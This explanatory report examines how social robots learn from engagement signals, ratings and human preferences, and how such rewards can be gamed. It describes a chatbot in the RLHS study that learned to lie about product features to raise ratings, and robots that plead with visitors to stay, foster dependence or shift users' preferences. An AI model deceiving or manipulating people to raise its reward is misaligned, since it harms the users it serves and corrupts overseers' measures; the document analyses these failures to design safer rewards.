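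Ratings from a few people could also be used to train a program that estimates everyone else's satisfaction. Schiffmann and colleagues tried to detect the least satisfied third of their 46 visitors from posture, facial expression and distance. Their best model classified 97.8% of the visitors correctly, whereas always guessing "satisfied" would have been correct for 67%. However, they compared 12 models and selected from hundreds of features in a tiny dataset, and they warn that the result may partly reflect overfitting. Even a reliable estimator would have been trained only on people who agreed to answer.

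### Children and people with dementia

Young children often give everything the same score. *Using the Smileyometer to measure UX with children* (Read and Horton, 2025) reviews about twenty years of research with a scale of five smiley faces. In one study, 47 children aged 7 to 9 and 26 aged 12 to 13 rated a set of online games. More than 40% of the younger children gave every game the same score, compared with less than 10% of the older ones.

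If a child gives every robot the top score, those ratings don't help the learning algorithm determine which behaviour is better. Suppose 40% of children do this, and two speech styles differ in success rate by 20 percentage points among the rest. The measured difference across all children shrinks to 12 points, and the robot needs nearly three times as many ratings to detect it.

Young children can still tell good experiences from mediocre ones. In another study that Read and Horton describe, six- and seven-year-olds gave one product an average of 4.8 out of 5 and two others about 3.5, much as adult experts had predicted. Practice may also help. Before one robot study, children practised using the faces to rate ice cream, broccoli and stubbing a toe.

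The form of the scale can also affect ratings. In *Comparing a Robot Tutee to a Human Tutee*, children's enjoyment ratings bunched at the top of the range on a questionnaire but not on a continuous scale. The researchers also thought some children might have given the answers they believed adults wanted.

Some people with dementia can't complete a questionnaire, so *An Acceptance Test for Assistive Robots* relies on an observer who scores patients' reactions while a therapist guides the session. The researchers tried this with 20 patients and a Pepper robot. In *Cultural Feasibility of Conversational Robots for Dementia Care in India*, however, 11 people living with dementia filled in a questionnaire about the robots they had tried.

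Carers could rate a robot on behalf of the person they care for, but they may enjoy it more than that person does. *Independent Living for Older Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, a review, reports that 73% of carers described positive interactions with robots, compared with 43% of people with dementia. A robot trained on carers' ratings could therefore learn to please the carer instead of the person with dementia. An observer's score has the same weakness as an engagement estimate, because both rely on outward signs.

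### Pleasing people at the moment of rating

Even if everyone rated honestly, a robot could learn to keep people satisfied only until they had given their rating. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this problem with shopping chatbots. In the experiment, a customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see the product details. The customer's rating at the end of the conversation partly reflects how well they expect the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot can raise that expectation by lying.

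The researchers trained one chatbot on judgements made at the end of the conversation. They trained another on judgements made after simulating the customer's purchase and its outcome. A large language model played the customer and the judge in both cases. The chatbot trained on immediate judgements learned to claim that products had features they lacked, while the other admitted when nothing suitable was available.

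Then 200 people each tried one of the two chatbots and rated it after deciding whether to buy. After buyers learned whether the product met their requirements, everyone gave a second rating.

| Measure | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on judgements after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
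| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

A company that looked only at the first ratings would have slightly preferred the chatbot that misled people. That chatbot's customers averaged below 0 on the researchers' measure of benefit, where buying nothing scores 0 and buying an unsuitable product scores −1, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. Their first ratings showed no significant correlation with how much they had benefited.

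A robot that gives directions could exploit the same weakness. If it confidently sends a visitor to the wrong floor, the visitor may thank it, say goodbye and give it a 7 before discovering the mistake. That conversation would count as a success under all three of Song and colleagues' rewards.

### A rating at the exit or days later

An exit rating is easy to collect and clearly refers to the conversation that has just ended. But people know more days later, when they have found the shop or missed it and can tell whether an hour with a companion robot cheered them up or only made them lose sleep.

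Liang and colleagues' experiment shows the value of this knowledge but not the effect of time, because participants gave both ratings in the same session. Over several days, people may forget details or let a good or bad week affect their answer. Those who answer may mostly be people who were delighted or angry.

Collecting ratings later also slows the robot's learning. If Sota had to wait three days for each rating, it would hold about 360 more conversations before it learned anything from the first. Thompson sampling can work with delayed rewards, but the robot would have no ratings to guide its choices for the first quarter of a 12-day trial. Researchers would also need a way to reach people who had only stopped to ask for directions.

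Simulating outcomes avoids the wait for real ones. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation need not be perfect, as long as it can't be influenced by what the chatbot says to the customer. For a robot that gives directions, the simulation could be simple, because a program can check the directions against the mall's floor plan. It is much harder to simulate whether somebody will be glad next month that they spent their evenings with a robot.

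A designer could also keep the exit rating as the reward and ask a smaller sample of people for another rating later. If one style scores well at the exit but poorly a few days later, the designer can remove that style or change the reward. The later sample only has to be large enough to reveal a gap like the one between 3.74 and 2.65, not large enough to train the robot.

Companion robots make it easy to collect follow-up ratings, because the same person is there the next day. But the robot is still there too, and it can keep influencing how that person remembers last week, for example by telling them how lonely they were before it arrived. A shopping chatbot, by comparison, can't change a television after the customer has bought it. Asking for ratings by phone while the robot is switched off would remove some of this influence, but not an attachment that had already formed. A person who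 has become dependent on a robot may rate it highly whenever they are asked.

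## Preference learning for social robots

A child who gives every robot five smiley faces may still know which of two robots they would rather play with again. Preference learning uses choices like this instead of scores. For example, de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, used it to improve how a simulated wheeled robot drives past a person. The method has five steps:

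1. Show someone two behaviours. The researchers trained four versions of the robot to drive differently and showed pairs of them making the same trip.
2. Record which behaviour the person prefers.
3. Fit a reward to the choices, so that preferred behaviours get higher scores.
4. Train the robot to earn as much of this reward as it can.
5. Collect new comparisons of what the robot now does, and repeat.

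De Heuvel and colleagues went through the steps once. Repeating them is useful because a newly trained robot may behave in ways that nobody has judged, for which the fitted reward is little more than a guess. The researchers gave the learned reward a weight of only 20%. The other 80% was an ordinary reward for reaching the goal without collisions, so the preferences mainly affected how the robot drove.

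### Fitting the reward

Most versions of the method use the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two scores into the probability of a choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

R(A) and R(B) are the rewards for the two behaviours. If they are equal, the probability is 0.5. If R(A) is one point higher, the probability is 0.73, and if it is two points higher, the probability is 0.88.

Suppose 100 people watch recordings of two visits to the museum robot. In visit A, the robot gives clear directions to the cloakroom and says goodbye after two minutes. In visit B, it gives the same directions a piece at a time, begs the visitor to stay, and keeps the visitor there for ten minutes. Eighty people prefer A. Both rewards start at 0, so the model first predicts an even split. Fitting raises R(A) and lowers R(B) until the prediction is 80%, when R(A) − R(B) is ln(80/20), or about 1.39.

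| Visit | Reward for dwell time | Reward learned from preferences |
|---|---|---|
| A: short and helpful | 2 | 0.69 |
| B: long and clinging | 10 | −0.69 |

A robot trained on dwell time would learn to cling, and one trained on these preferences would learn to say goodbye.

To score visits that nobody has compared, the program needs features, which the designer can choose or a neural network can find. If the feature is the number of minutes the robot held up a visitor who wanted to leave, and visit B had eight such minutes, each minute lowers the score by about 0.17 points. If the only feature is the total length of the visit, each minute also lowers the score by 0.17 points, but the robot learns to cut short the stories that people enjoy.

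The formula uses only the difference between the rewards, so adding the same number to both doesn't change the predicted choice. This causes a problem when all the clips have the same length. An extra point for every second would add 10 points to each of two ten-second clips, leaving the difference unchanged. But in training, the robot would get an extra point for every second it delayed a goodbye. Comparing whole visits of different lengths avoids this problem.

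A comparison also doesn't show whether either behaviour is acceptable. For *InterSocialBench*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people what a companion robot should do in various situations at home. Participants chose a favourite option and marked the options they found appropriate or inappropriate. In one scenario, 12 of 17 people found it appropriate for the robot to keep someone quiet company, but only one made this their first choice. An unacceptable behaviour can also win a comparison. If both clips show a robot begging, people may always choose the gentler plea, even though nobody wanted to hear either.

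### Live approval from a trainer

Some robots learn from a person who approves or disapproves of their actions as they happen. The program fits a model of what the person wants, but this is not preference learning in the strict sense because the person doesn't compare alternatives. Knox and Stone (2009) introduced a well-known version called TAMER in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*.

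In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal used feedback from a person to train a wheeled social robot called Nexi. The trainer held a presentation remote with one button worth +1 and another worth −1. Since people need a moment to react, the program credited each press to what the robot had been doing 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier. The program learned to predict how much approval the robot would get for turning left, turning right, moving forward or staying still, depending on where the trainer had put an object. The robot then took the action with the highest prediction.

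TAMER uses a discount factor of 0, on the assumption that trainers already consider the long-term effects of an action when they judge it. The robot therefore gains nothing by giving up approval now to change the person and get more later. But the method then depends on the trainer's foresight. Someone who likes being followed around the house will reward the robot for following them, even if this harms their other relationships.

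Nexi learned five behaviours, each in 5 to 27 minutes of active training. One was to stop at a conversational distance from the object. The quickest to learn was a "toy tantrum", in which the robot turned from side to side until the object was in front of it again. Knox was the only trainer, so other people might need longer. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, by the same three researchers, describes a simulated robot that learned either to follow a person or to avoid them. Live approval doesn't favour either behaviour in advance, whereas a reward for nearness would favour following.

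A learner's displays can affect the feedback it gets. Knox and colleagues mention an experiment in which showing trainers the learner's confidence or past performance changed how much feedback they gave. Li, Hung and colleagues, in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, treat this as a way to get more and better training data. A social robot that looked sad after every −1 might instead discourage trainers from giving negative feedback.

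### Duelling bandits

A duelling bandit tries two options at a time and learns only which one the person prefers. In *Exploring Embodiment and Dueling Bandit Learning for Preference Adaptation in Human-Robot Interaction*, Schneider and Kummert used one to rank five kinds of exercise for each of 53 people. The program recorded how often each kind beat each of the others, and chose the next pair with a form of Thompson sampling, the method the mall robot used. After 20 comparisons, which took about ten minutes, it ranked the exercises by how many of the others each one beat.

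These rankings had significantly smaller errors than random ones, but random ranking is a weak baseline. People gave their own ranking only if they were dissatisfied with the program's, which may have made its errors look smaller. They also chose between names of exercises on a screen without doing any of them, so their choices may differ from what they would prefer after trying the exercises.

A duelling bandit doesn't have to give each option a score, which helps when preferences go in a circle. If someone prefers a chat to a game, a game to a story and a story to a chat, no three scores can reproduce all three choices. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) says that such cycles are frequent. It gives the example of someone who prefers fast robots to slow ones and silent robots to talkative ones, but is startled by a robot that is both fast and silent. A single reward could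 handle that case by scoring the combination. The paper also warns that comparing every pair exhausts people with motor impairments. The number of pairs rises from 10 with five options to 190 with 20.

### Choosing the questions

A program can save effort by asking only informative questions. If the fitted reward already predicts a 95% chance that the person will prefer one behaviour, the answer will probably add little. It will probably add more when the predicted chance is close to 50%, provided that the person can tell the two behaviours apart.

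Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving through Interaction* that such questions can frustrate people. As the program's estimate improves, the most informative questions increasingly involve behaviours with rewards near zero, so the person sees no progress even though the robot is learning. Showing variations on the current favourite produces better behaviours, but they can look too similar to rank. The researchers therefore generate many variations, sort them into groups, and show one typical member of each group. People used this method to teach gestures to a social robot called Blossom and handovers to a robot arm, and they preferred it to existing methods.

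Tests of this kind don't always measure what people want. In *CRED* (2026), researchers told 25 participants that driving over grass might waste energy, so that there would be a correct reward to recover. This is a sensible way to check the algorithm, but it reveals little about which routes the participants would have liked.

### Rewards from facial reactions

People's spontaneous reactions can also replace deliberate answers. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* describes a two-stage method. In the first stage, 17 people watched a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's score, so the researchers knew which events the viewers should welcome. A neural network learned to predict these gains and losses from the viewers' facial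 expressions and head movements.

In the second stage, ten new people each watched a taxi for one session as it learned from their reactions. The taxi did better than a random policy in nine sessions. In seven, it finished by giving the highest probability to a reward that would lead to the best behaviour. The six researchers had also tried to rank the three events by looking at the first group's faces, and only one of them clearly beat chance.

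EMPATHIC falls between explicit and implicit feedback because the viewers made no deliberate judgments, but the researchers trained the network on known gains and losses. This training gives EMPATHIC an advantage over a score for how engaged someone looks, because a grimace can count against the robot even if the person keeps watching.

The method would be harder to use on a robot that clings. The viewers sat alone with nothing else to do, whereas a visitor who wants to leave may smile out of politeness. *REACT* (2024), which provides two datasets of reactions to robots, found preliminary evidence that the meaning of a reaction depends on what happened earlier in the interaction. *EMPATHIC* also warns that someone could record people's reactions without consent and use them to make messages more persuasive. A robot could use the same network to find out which plea is most likely to make a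 visitor stay.

Dennler (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, uses another kind of natural behaviour, the options people explore while customising a robot called Kuri. From these, a program learns which features of the robot's signals matter to people. It learned from 25 people, and 42 others then took part in testing the results. Exploring an option is only weak evidence of liking it, since people also look at things because they are odd.

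### Rare accidents and attitudes to risk

Preference learning usually assumes that people weigh each possible outcome by its probability. Suppose a robot can take a shortcut past a pedestrian, with a 99% chance of gaining 1 point and a 1% chance of bumping the pedestrian and losing 20. The average is 0.99 − 0.20 = 0.79, so somebody who reasons this way would accept the shortcut. Many people would refuse, because they give rare disasters extra weight and mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. A standard learning algorithm can fit the refusal only by setting the penalty for a bump to at least 99 points. This overstates how bad people think a bump is, and could make the robot too timid elsewhere.

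*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulation of social navigation. A robot moving among pedestrians had seven possible moves, and the program simulated each move 50 times to find its range of outcomes. Simulated users then compared the moves. Some compared average outcomes, while others followed cumulative prospect theory, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman's model of how people treat risk. In one version, a loss counted 2.25 times as much as an equal gain.

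The researchers fitted two learners to the choices of simulated users. One assumed that users judge options by their average reward, and the other estimated the user's attitude to risk along with the reward. With risk-sensitive users, the second learner chose moves that were much closer in value to the ones the users would have picked, and it improved as it saw more comparisons. With users who relied on averages, the simpler learner did better, so the gain came from matching the learner to the user.

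A social robot might make a plea that amuses most children but badly frightens one in a hundred. A typical clip would show only an amused child, so anyone comparing two robots would also need to know about the rare fright. The learning algorithm would have to account for how strongly people react to such a risk.

### Disagreement and inconsistency

The same person may also choose differently when the view changes. De Heuvel and colleagues had 31 people judge the same 25 pairs of trips in a virtual-reality headset, in first-person video and in video from above. Between any two views, people made the same choice only 67% to 69% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Nobody judged a pair twice in the same view, so some of the disagreement is probably ordinary inconsistency. But the robot trained on headset choices also kept farther from the person, staying at least 1.33 metres away on an average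 trip, compared with 1.20 metres for the one trained on choices from the overhead video. An observer looking down at a path may care less about personal space than someone who sees the robot coming.

People can choose inconsistently even when the scenario stays the same. When Xu and colleagues repeated one scenario in their questionnaire, 56 of 99 people picked a different favourite. They usually had about ten options, which makes repeating a choice harder than with two, and we can't tell from a single repeat whether they were careless or had really changed their minds. People also disagreed with each other, and the most popular choice in a scenario got 51.5% of the votes on average.

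A single reward fitted to everyone's answers tends to follow the majority. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead sort users into a few groups. The program assigns each person to the group whose reward best explains their answers, refits the rewards, and repeats. Each group then gets its own policy, so a manufacturer has only a few policies to check before release. In tests with simulated walking robots, this served users better overall than one policy for everyone. *StARS* (2026) reports that modelling each annotator's preferences improved the choice of socially appropriate actions.

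Grouping users by their choices can also separate them by weakness. If lonely users tend to choose the robot that pleads with them to stay, they become a group and get that robot, while everyone else gets one that says goodbye.

### Whose preferences count

Suppose a six-year-old who has been playing with a robot at home gets up to go. The robot could say goodbye, or it could say it will be lonely, in which case the child stays for ten more minutes. No study seems to have compared how children, parents and others judge such a scene, but their judgments could plausibly differ.

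The child knows best what the plea felt like. They may have found it upsetting, or may prefer it because it led to another game. But a six-year-old is unlikely to consider what a year of such pleas would do. An observer watching without sound might see only ten more minutes of happy play, and might be appalled if they heard the plea. A parent might prefer the goodbye at bedtime but welcome the plea while cooking dinner. The robot's owner may be the parent, a nursery or a rental company, and a company may like long sessions because customers who use the robot more keep paying for it.

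Pooling the answers still means choosing between these people. Suppose 60% of children and 20% of parents prefer the plea. With equal numbers of answers from each group, the plea wins 40% of comparisons and the robot learns to say goodbye. With three children's answers for every parent's, the plea wins half, and with four, the robot learns to beg. Its behaviour would then depend on which group was easier to recruit. Kim and colleagues mention a related concern, the "tyranny of the crowdworker", in which a small group of annotators sets the direction for everyone.

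Parents have a good claim to decide when playtime ends, because they are responsible for the child. But a parent's convenience doesn't justify making the child feel guilty. A company's preference for longer sessions has the weakest claim, since training on it would in effect reward engagement again. Observers can spot pressure that the child can't recognise, but they can't tell whether the child wanted to go.

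Even for one person, different ways of measuring preference can give different results. Steinfeld and Simmons describe a robot exercise coach that was either firm or encouraging. The style people performed best with was not always the one they enjoyed most or said they preferred.

### Whether preferences solve the problem

Preferences improve on dwell time because they don't automatically favour long visits, but each judgement takes more time and money to collect. De Heuvel and colleagues paid people €15 for a session of about an hour with 75 comparisons, which is 20 cents and about 48 seconds per comparison, including the time for questionnaires. In *PAWS* (2026), ten people made 500 comparisons for each of two simulated robot-arm tasks. At 48 seconds each, 500 comparisons would take less than seven hours, but they would take about 167 hours if each one involved two ten-minute visits. An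 engagement estimator that gives one score per second produces 500 scores in just over eight minutes.

Language models could make comparisons more cheaply, but they are currently a poor substitute for people. Xu and colleagues had seven models answer their questions as 16 personalities. People made an average of 4.7 different choices per scenario, compared with 2.1 to 3.5 for the models. When the personalities voted, GPT-5.6-sol's votes matched a person's favourite 41% of the time and went to something that person considered inappropriate 12% of the time.

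People who judge short clips also miss harms that build up slowly. A robot that says "one more thing" as somebody leaves may look charming in a 30-second clip, and even a recording of the whole visit won't show how it feels to hear this every evening for a year. Having people compare two companion robots over several months would show more, but each person would provide only one comparison. The comparison would also be hard to make fair, because the first robot might change what the person wants from the second.

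A robot can also win comparisons by changing the people who make them. In the museum example, 20% of people preferred the clinging visit, so its reward was 1.39 points lower than the other visit's. Suppose a companion robot gradually persuades its users that wanting to leave is unkind, and 60% now prefer to be begged to stay. Refitting the reward puts clinging 0.41 points ahead. The formula would give the same result if preferences had shifted because the robot had become better company. The chatbots that learned to exploit simulated users' approval show that training can lead a system to exploit such opportunities, though they learned from ratings rather than comparisons.

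Using outside observers prevents the robot from flattering the people who judge it, but it can still learn behaviours that look good only on a recording, such as delivering a plea so cheerfully that observers take it for a joke.

| | Engagement proxies | Explicit ratings | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Very little per score once the sensors work | A few seconds of a person's time | Time to watch two behaviours and choose |
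| Delay | Seconds, or days for return visits | End of the visit, or days later | Time to collect choices and fit a reward, after which scoring is immediate |
| Coverage | Everyone the sensors detect | People who agree to answer | The people asked and the behaviours shown, with guesses for the rest |
| Known bias | Counts waiting, politeness and novelty as interest | Generous scores, and unhappy people who leave without answering | Depends on the view and on who is asked, and misses slow harms |
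| How a robot could game it | Delay goodbyes, plead or foster dependence | Please people until they have answered, or mislead them about the outcome | Look good in clips, or change what users prefer |

A robot would have to game each signal differently, so a designer can train on one and check the others. If the robot makes visits longer by pleading, observers who hear it will probably prefer the earlier version. This check works less well when someone has come to depend on a companion robot, because all three signals may then improve together.

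## Reward designs that respect a person's wish to leave

Checking one signal against another won't always expose a problem, so designers can also change what earns reward or restrict what the robot may do. Most remedies address only one or two of the four routes to manipulation: reward that adds up over a long visit, errors in the score, reward gained by changing people, and pressure on those who give in.

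### Penalising discomfort

The most direct remedy is to subtract points when the robot bothers somebody. Ozaki, Ishihara and colleagues (2019), in *Can User-Centered Reinforcement Learning Allow a Robot to Attract Passersby*, tried this in the entrance of a Japanese company's offices. A Sota robot, the same model used in the mall trial, called out to people walking past an exhibition. The researchers wanted it to attract visitors who were bored with waiting, but not bother people on their way to the toilet.

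A depth camera tracked each person's position and head angle. From these, software estimated whether the person was passing by, looking, hesitating, approaching, already interacting or leaving. The robot had ten actions, such as waiting five seconds, greeting the person, remarking on the rain or explaining how to start the service. Its reward had three terms:

r = Vₐ + V_g − V_s

Vₐ applies whenever the robot does anything other than wait. V_g applies when the person moves closer to using the service, and V_s when the person moves into a less comfortable state. The paper doesn't give the sizes of these terms.

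The robot used Q-learning for three days, starting with values the researchers wrote by hand to favour greeting people. They then switched learning off and compared the trained robot with the original. Each case below is one passer-by crossing the camera's view.

| What happened | Before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Robot called, person used the service | 11 | 7 |
| Robot called, person didn't use it | 59 | 23 |
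| Robot didn't call, person used it | 0 | 0 |
| Robot didn't call, person didn't use it | 17 | 92 |

The researchers counted the first and last rows as correct decisions. By that measure, accuracy rose from 28 out of 87 (0.322) to 99 out of 122 (0.811).

Nearly all of this gain came from calling out less. The robot called to 80% of passers-by before learning and 25% afterwards. If it had cut its calls by that much but chosen people no better than before, its accuracy would still have reached 0.793. Its calls succeeded slightly more often after learning (23%, up from 16%), but chance could easily explain the difference. A robot that never called to anybody would have scored at least 0.874 in the first period and 0.943 in the second, higher than the trained robot.

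The accuracy measure favours silence because it doesn't count missed opportunities. If a greeting would have interested someone but the robot stayed quiet, that person is usually counted as correctly left alone. The robot became less intrusive, but the share of passers-by who used the service fell from 13% to 6%, so it probably also became less useful to the company.

Ozaki and colleagues inferred discomfort from calls that didn't lead to use of the service, rather than asking passers-by how they felt. They based this inference on their own earlier study of how people react to a robot's greeting. Such calls fell from 68% of passers-by to 19%, a large improvement by that measure. But the paper's claim that the robot avoids causing discomfort rests on a test that compared accuracy, not discomfort.

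An earlier robot by Mitsunaga and colleagues (2005) read small body signals of discomfort during an interaction and adjusted its distance, how often it met the person's gaze, and the speed and timing of its movements. It learned by policy gradient, estimating how small changes to these settings affected the reward and then moving them in the direction that improved it. Because it could adjust only these settings, it could not learn to plead with a person to stay. A pilot study with twelve people showed that it could adapt to individuals.

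If a robot can plead with people to stay, the penalty for causing discomfort must outweigh the reward from pleading. In the earlier goodbye example, a plea gained an average of 2 points within the session. If every plea causes discomfort but the camera detects it only half the time, the penalty has to exceed 4 points. Pleas to lonely visitors gained 3.5 points each. If these visitors hide their discomfort and the camera detects it only one time in five, the penalty has to exceed 17.5 points, and the robot would lose that much for every false alarm in an ordinary conversation.

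A discomfort penalty can correct some errors in the engagement score, but only when the discomfort is visible. It would hardly discourage a robot from using the hook "one more thing", which people found no less enjoyable than continuing without it. It also wouldn't prevent a robot from targeting people who hide their discomfort out of politeness.

### Rewarding people who look pleased

*A General, Evolution-Inspired Reward Function for Social Robotics* (Kingsford, 2022) proposes a more general score, the Social Reward Function, which combines estimates of emotion from the face and voice and adds reward for a person's presence. Kingsford chose cues that infants seem to recognise without being taught, hoping the cues would work across cultures. The software gives each emotion a positive or negative weight and adds up the results at every time step.

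Kingsford tested the function on 437 ten-second YouTube clips of people, each labeled with how much a robot should be rewarded for having caused the scene. The function's score had a correlation of 0.491 with these labels, so it accounted for about a quarter of their variation. Facial expression alone correlated almost as well, at 0.486, compared with 0.142 for the voice. Neutral scenes received lower scores on average than slightly negative ones, partly because the software misclassified lively speech as anger or fear.

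None of the clips used to test the function showed people interacting with a robot, because pandemic restrictions prevented such experiments. Kingsford warns that a robot could raise its score by constantly surprising people or making them laugh nervously. One proposed safeguard is to train a second program to search for behaviour that scores well but that human judges dislike.

This reward improves on dwell time because an unhappy person who stays can lower the score. But rewarding presence still favors long visits, and so does rewarding smiles if the robot adds up points at every step. A visitor who smiles politely through five minutes of the robot's pleading could produce a higher score than one who leaves happy after two minutes.

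### Rewarding the purpose

A designer can instead reward the robot for doing its job. Suppose the museum robot gets 5 points when it has fully answered a visitor's question and nothing for the time it spends answering. With a discount factor of 0.9 per minute, directions to the cloakroom are worth 5 points if the robot gives them immediately and about 3.3 if it takes four minutes longer, so the robot earns more by being quick.

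Many designs reward a robot both for serving its purpose and for engaging people. *Engagement in Human-Agent Interaction*, a survey, describes a Pepper tutor by Gao and colleagues that learned which supportive remarks to make while people solved logic puzzles. The robot was trained to increase both their progress and their positive reactions to it. When the two rewards are added together, enough positive reactions can make up for poor progress, so the designer has to limit how much engagement can add to the total.

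The July 2026 paper *Responsible Personalisation* argues that robots should promote productive engagement, which leads to results such as learning, instead of simply maximising involvement. A rehabilitation robot might do this by showing people how far they have come towards their goals. The paper warns that if a robot's objective is engagement, its performance figures can't reveal manipulation, because successful manipulation raises them. Researchers therefore have to judge the robot's influence against the user's goals. But the paper lists as an open question how to measure meaningful engagement, as distinct from frequency, duration or attachment.

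#### A test of productive engagement

In *Social robots as skilled ignorant peers for supporting learning*, Nasir, Bruno and Dillenbourg (2024) tried to measure productive engagement. Students aged 9 to 14 worked in pairs on a game about connecting gold mines by rail as cheaply as possible. The robot couldn't solve the problem, but it could suggest that the students talk to each other, explore other routes or reflect on their attempts. In an earlier study with 92 children, the researchers had found that lively speech, frequent interjections and few long pauses were associated with learning, and they used such signs to calculate a score.

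One version of the robot, Hermione, made suggestions only when this score dropped below a threshold. Another, Harry, made random suggestions from the same list every two to four minutes. 136 students took part, and the comparison included 52 pairs of them, 26 with each robot.

Learning did not differ significantly between the two groups. Students rated Hermione's suggestions as somewhat more useful than Harry's, but the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). The pairs with Harry had significantly higher productive-engagement scores. Those scores predicted learning in Harry's group, where the robot helped at random, but not in Hermione's, where the robot acted on the score.

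That could be an instance of Goodhart's law or, with 26 pairs in each group, chance. Either way, a designer can't assume that a sign of learning found in old recordings will stay reliable when a robot tries to produce it.

#### When the purpose appears only without the robot

For some purposes, the best test of a robot is what people do when it is gone. In *Engagement Is Not Transfer*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied 40 autistic children aged 5 to 9 who already had a Qrobot, a talking desktop penguin, at home. For eight weeks, a randomly chosen half of the families kept the robot and the other half put it away.

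| Average score | Kept the robot: start → end | Put it away: start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, rated by parents (lower is better) | 37.8 → 32.6 | 40.4 → 40.2 |
| Social motivation, rated by parents | 35.1 → 30.2 | 32.8 → 41.2 |
| Reading emotions from eyes (out of 28) | 13.8 → 13.3 | 13.8 → 16.6 |
| Empathy, rated by parents | 37.4 → 34.9 | 34.8 → 40.6 |

The children who kept the robot gave it an average of 98 out of 100 for ease of use, and most used it daily or almost daily. A robot trained to maximize engagement would have been rewarded for this. The robot seemed to calm them, which matters because anxiety is common among autistic children. But the children without it made more progress with people. One boy could answer the robot's questions about emotions, yet seemed confused or indifferent when his sister cried.

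The trial can't show that the robot itself slowed children's social progress. Parents knew which group they were in, and they supplied three of the four measures in the table. In 11 of the 18 families that put the robot away and completed the study, parents also did more activities with their children, such as reading or playing outdoors. This may have caused much of the improvement. The robot also wasn't learning from a reward, so the trial shows only that a robot's popularity and children's social progress can diverge.

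A designer would have to decide whether the robot is meant to calm a child or to help the child get on with other people, and would have to measure progress on the second goal away from the robot. A reward based on that progress arrives late and is expensive to collect, but it does not increase just because the child stays in the room with the robot.

When a task has a clear end, rewarding a robot for achieving its purpose removes most of what it gains from long visits. This doesn't guarantee that the robot will respect a refusal. A robot rewarded for completed exercises could press a person to do one more set, much as the robot Brian kept repeating its reminders after people said no. The approach helps least with companionship, where time together is part of the purpose.

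#### Engagement as a sign of trouble

A robot can still use engagement to notice when someone needs help. In the hospital-storeroom study by Hriscu and colleagues, the less intrusive robot spoke mainly when a silent participant turned to face it or reached a part of the task where people often needed help. It then offered to come over instead of approaching unasked.

People spent longer on the task with this robot than with the one that followed them, 342 seconds on average compared with 303, and spoke to it more often. A reward for time or turns would have favoured the less intrusive robot, but the extra time may partly have been a sign that people were struggling. Some participants felt less supported and more isolated with this robot, and those who took longer tended to feel less positive about the experience.

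This suggests using engagement to decide when to check on a person, rather than as a reward. If somebody falls silent or goes back and forth between the tables, the robot can ask once whether they want help and accept the answer. It gets no reward for prolonging the exchange, though it will still misread some people. The rules in the storeroom were fixed, so the study doesn't show whether a robot could learn good timing from a reward.

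### Stopping the count at the goodbye

The designer can also stop counting reward as soon as a person signals that they want to leave, for example by saying goodbye, turning towards the exit or picking up a coat. In the goodbye example, the robot then gets no reward for the five extra minutes that a plea might win. If it gets no reward for return visits either, it earns 0 points from that moment on whether it pleads or says goodbye, whereas pleading used to earn 2.

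When pleading and not pleading earn the same reward, training won't teach the robot to plead, but it also won't remove a pleading habit that the robot's language model learned from human writing. A small deduction for pleading or a small bonus for a clean ending would break the tie, though a large bonus could teach the robot to hurry people out.

The rule helps more if the robot also earns a point for each minute of a return visit. The figures below show how many points the robot gains or loses by pleading instead of saying goodbye.

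| Which minutes count | Lonely visitors | Other visitors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | +2.5 | −4.5 | −1 |
| Only those before a goodbye, plus return visits | −1 | −5 | −3 |

Under the rule, even a robot that can recognise lonely visitors scores highest by letting everyone go. It loses a point by pleading with lonely visitors, because the extra minutes no longer make up for their lower chance of returning.

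The result depends on detecting the goodbye. If the software misses it, the extra minutes count toward the reward as before. With lonely visitors, pleading increases the reward again once the software misses more than about 29% of their goodbyes, since 0.29 × 3.5 is about 1. If the reward ignores return visits, any missed goodbye gives the robot some incentive to plead. People who hint instead of saying goodbye, or whose speech the robot can't understand, would get the least protection.

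The designer must also decide when engagement should start counting toward the reward again after a goodbye. A visitor who says goodbye and then remembers a question has started a new conversation. But if any reply restarts the count, the robot can earn reward by provoking one, and many people answered Jessie's manipulative farewells just to repeat that they were leaving. It would be safer to restart the count only when the visitor makes a new request.

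Even if the robot detects every goodbye, it can gain reward by talking without a pause so that the person can't say goodbye, because the minutes before the signal still count. Pleas to stay could also increase reward if guilt made people more likely to return. At one point per minute, a plea that raised the chance of a ten-minute return visit from 0.5 to 0.6 would add one point on average. Not counting the minutes after a goodbye removes the immediate reward for pressuring the person to stay, but the robot can still gain reward by gradually changing the person.

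### Limits on what the robot may do

Capping the session time that counts toward reward limits how much a robot can gain from one person. With a cap of 30 minutes a day, the robot gets no reward for the thirty-first minute. But if someone wants to stop after ten minutes, the robot could still gain reward by keeping them for another twenty, so the cap is better at preventing very long sessions than at protecting a person's wish to leave. The cap should also apply to the whole day rather than to each session, or the robot could gain more reward by starting more sessions.

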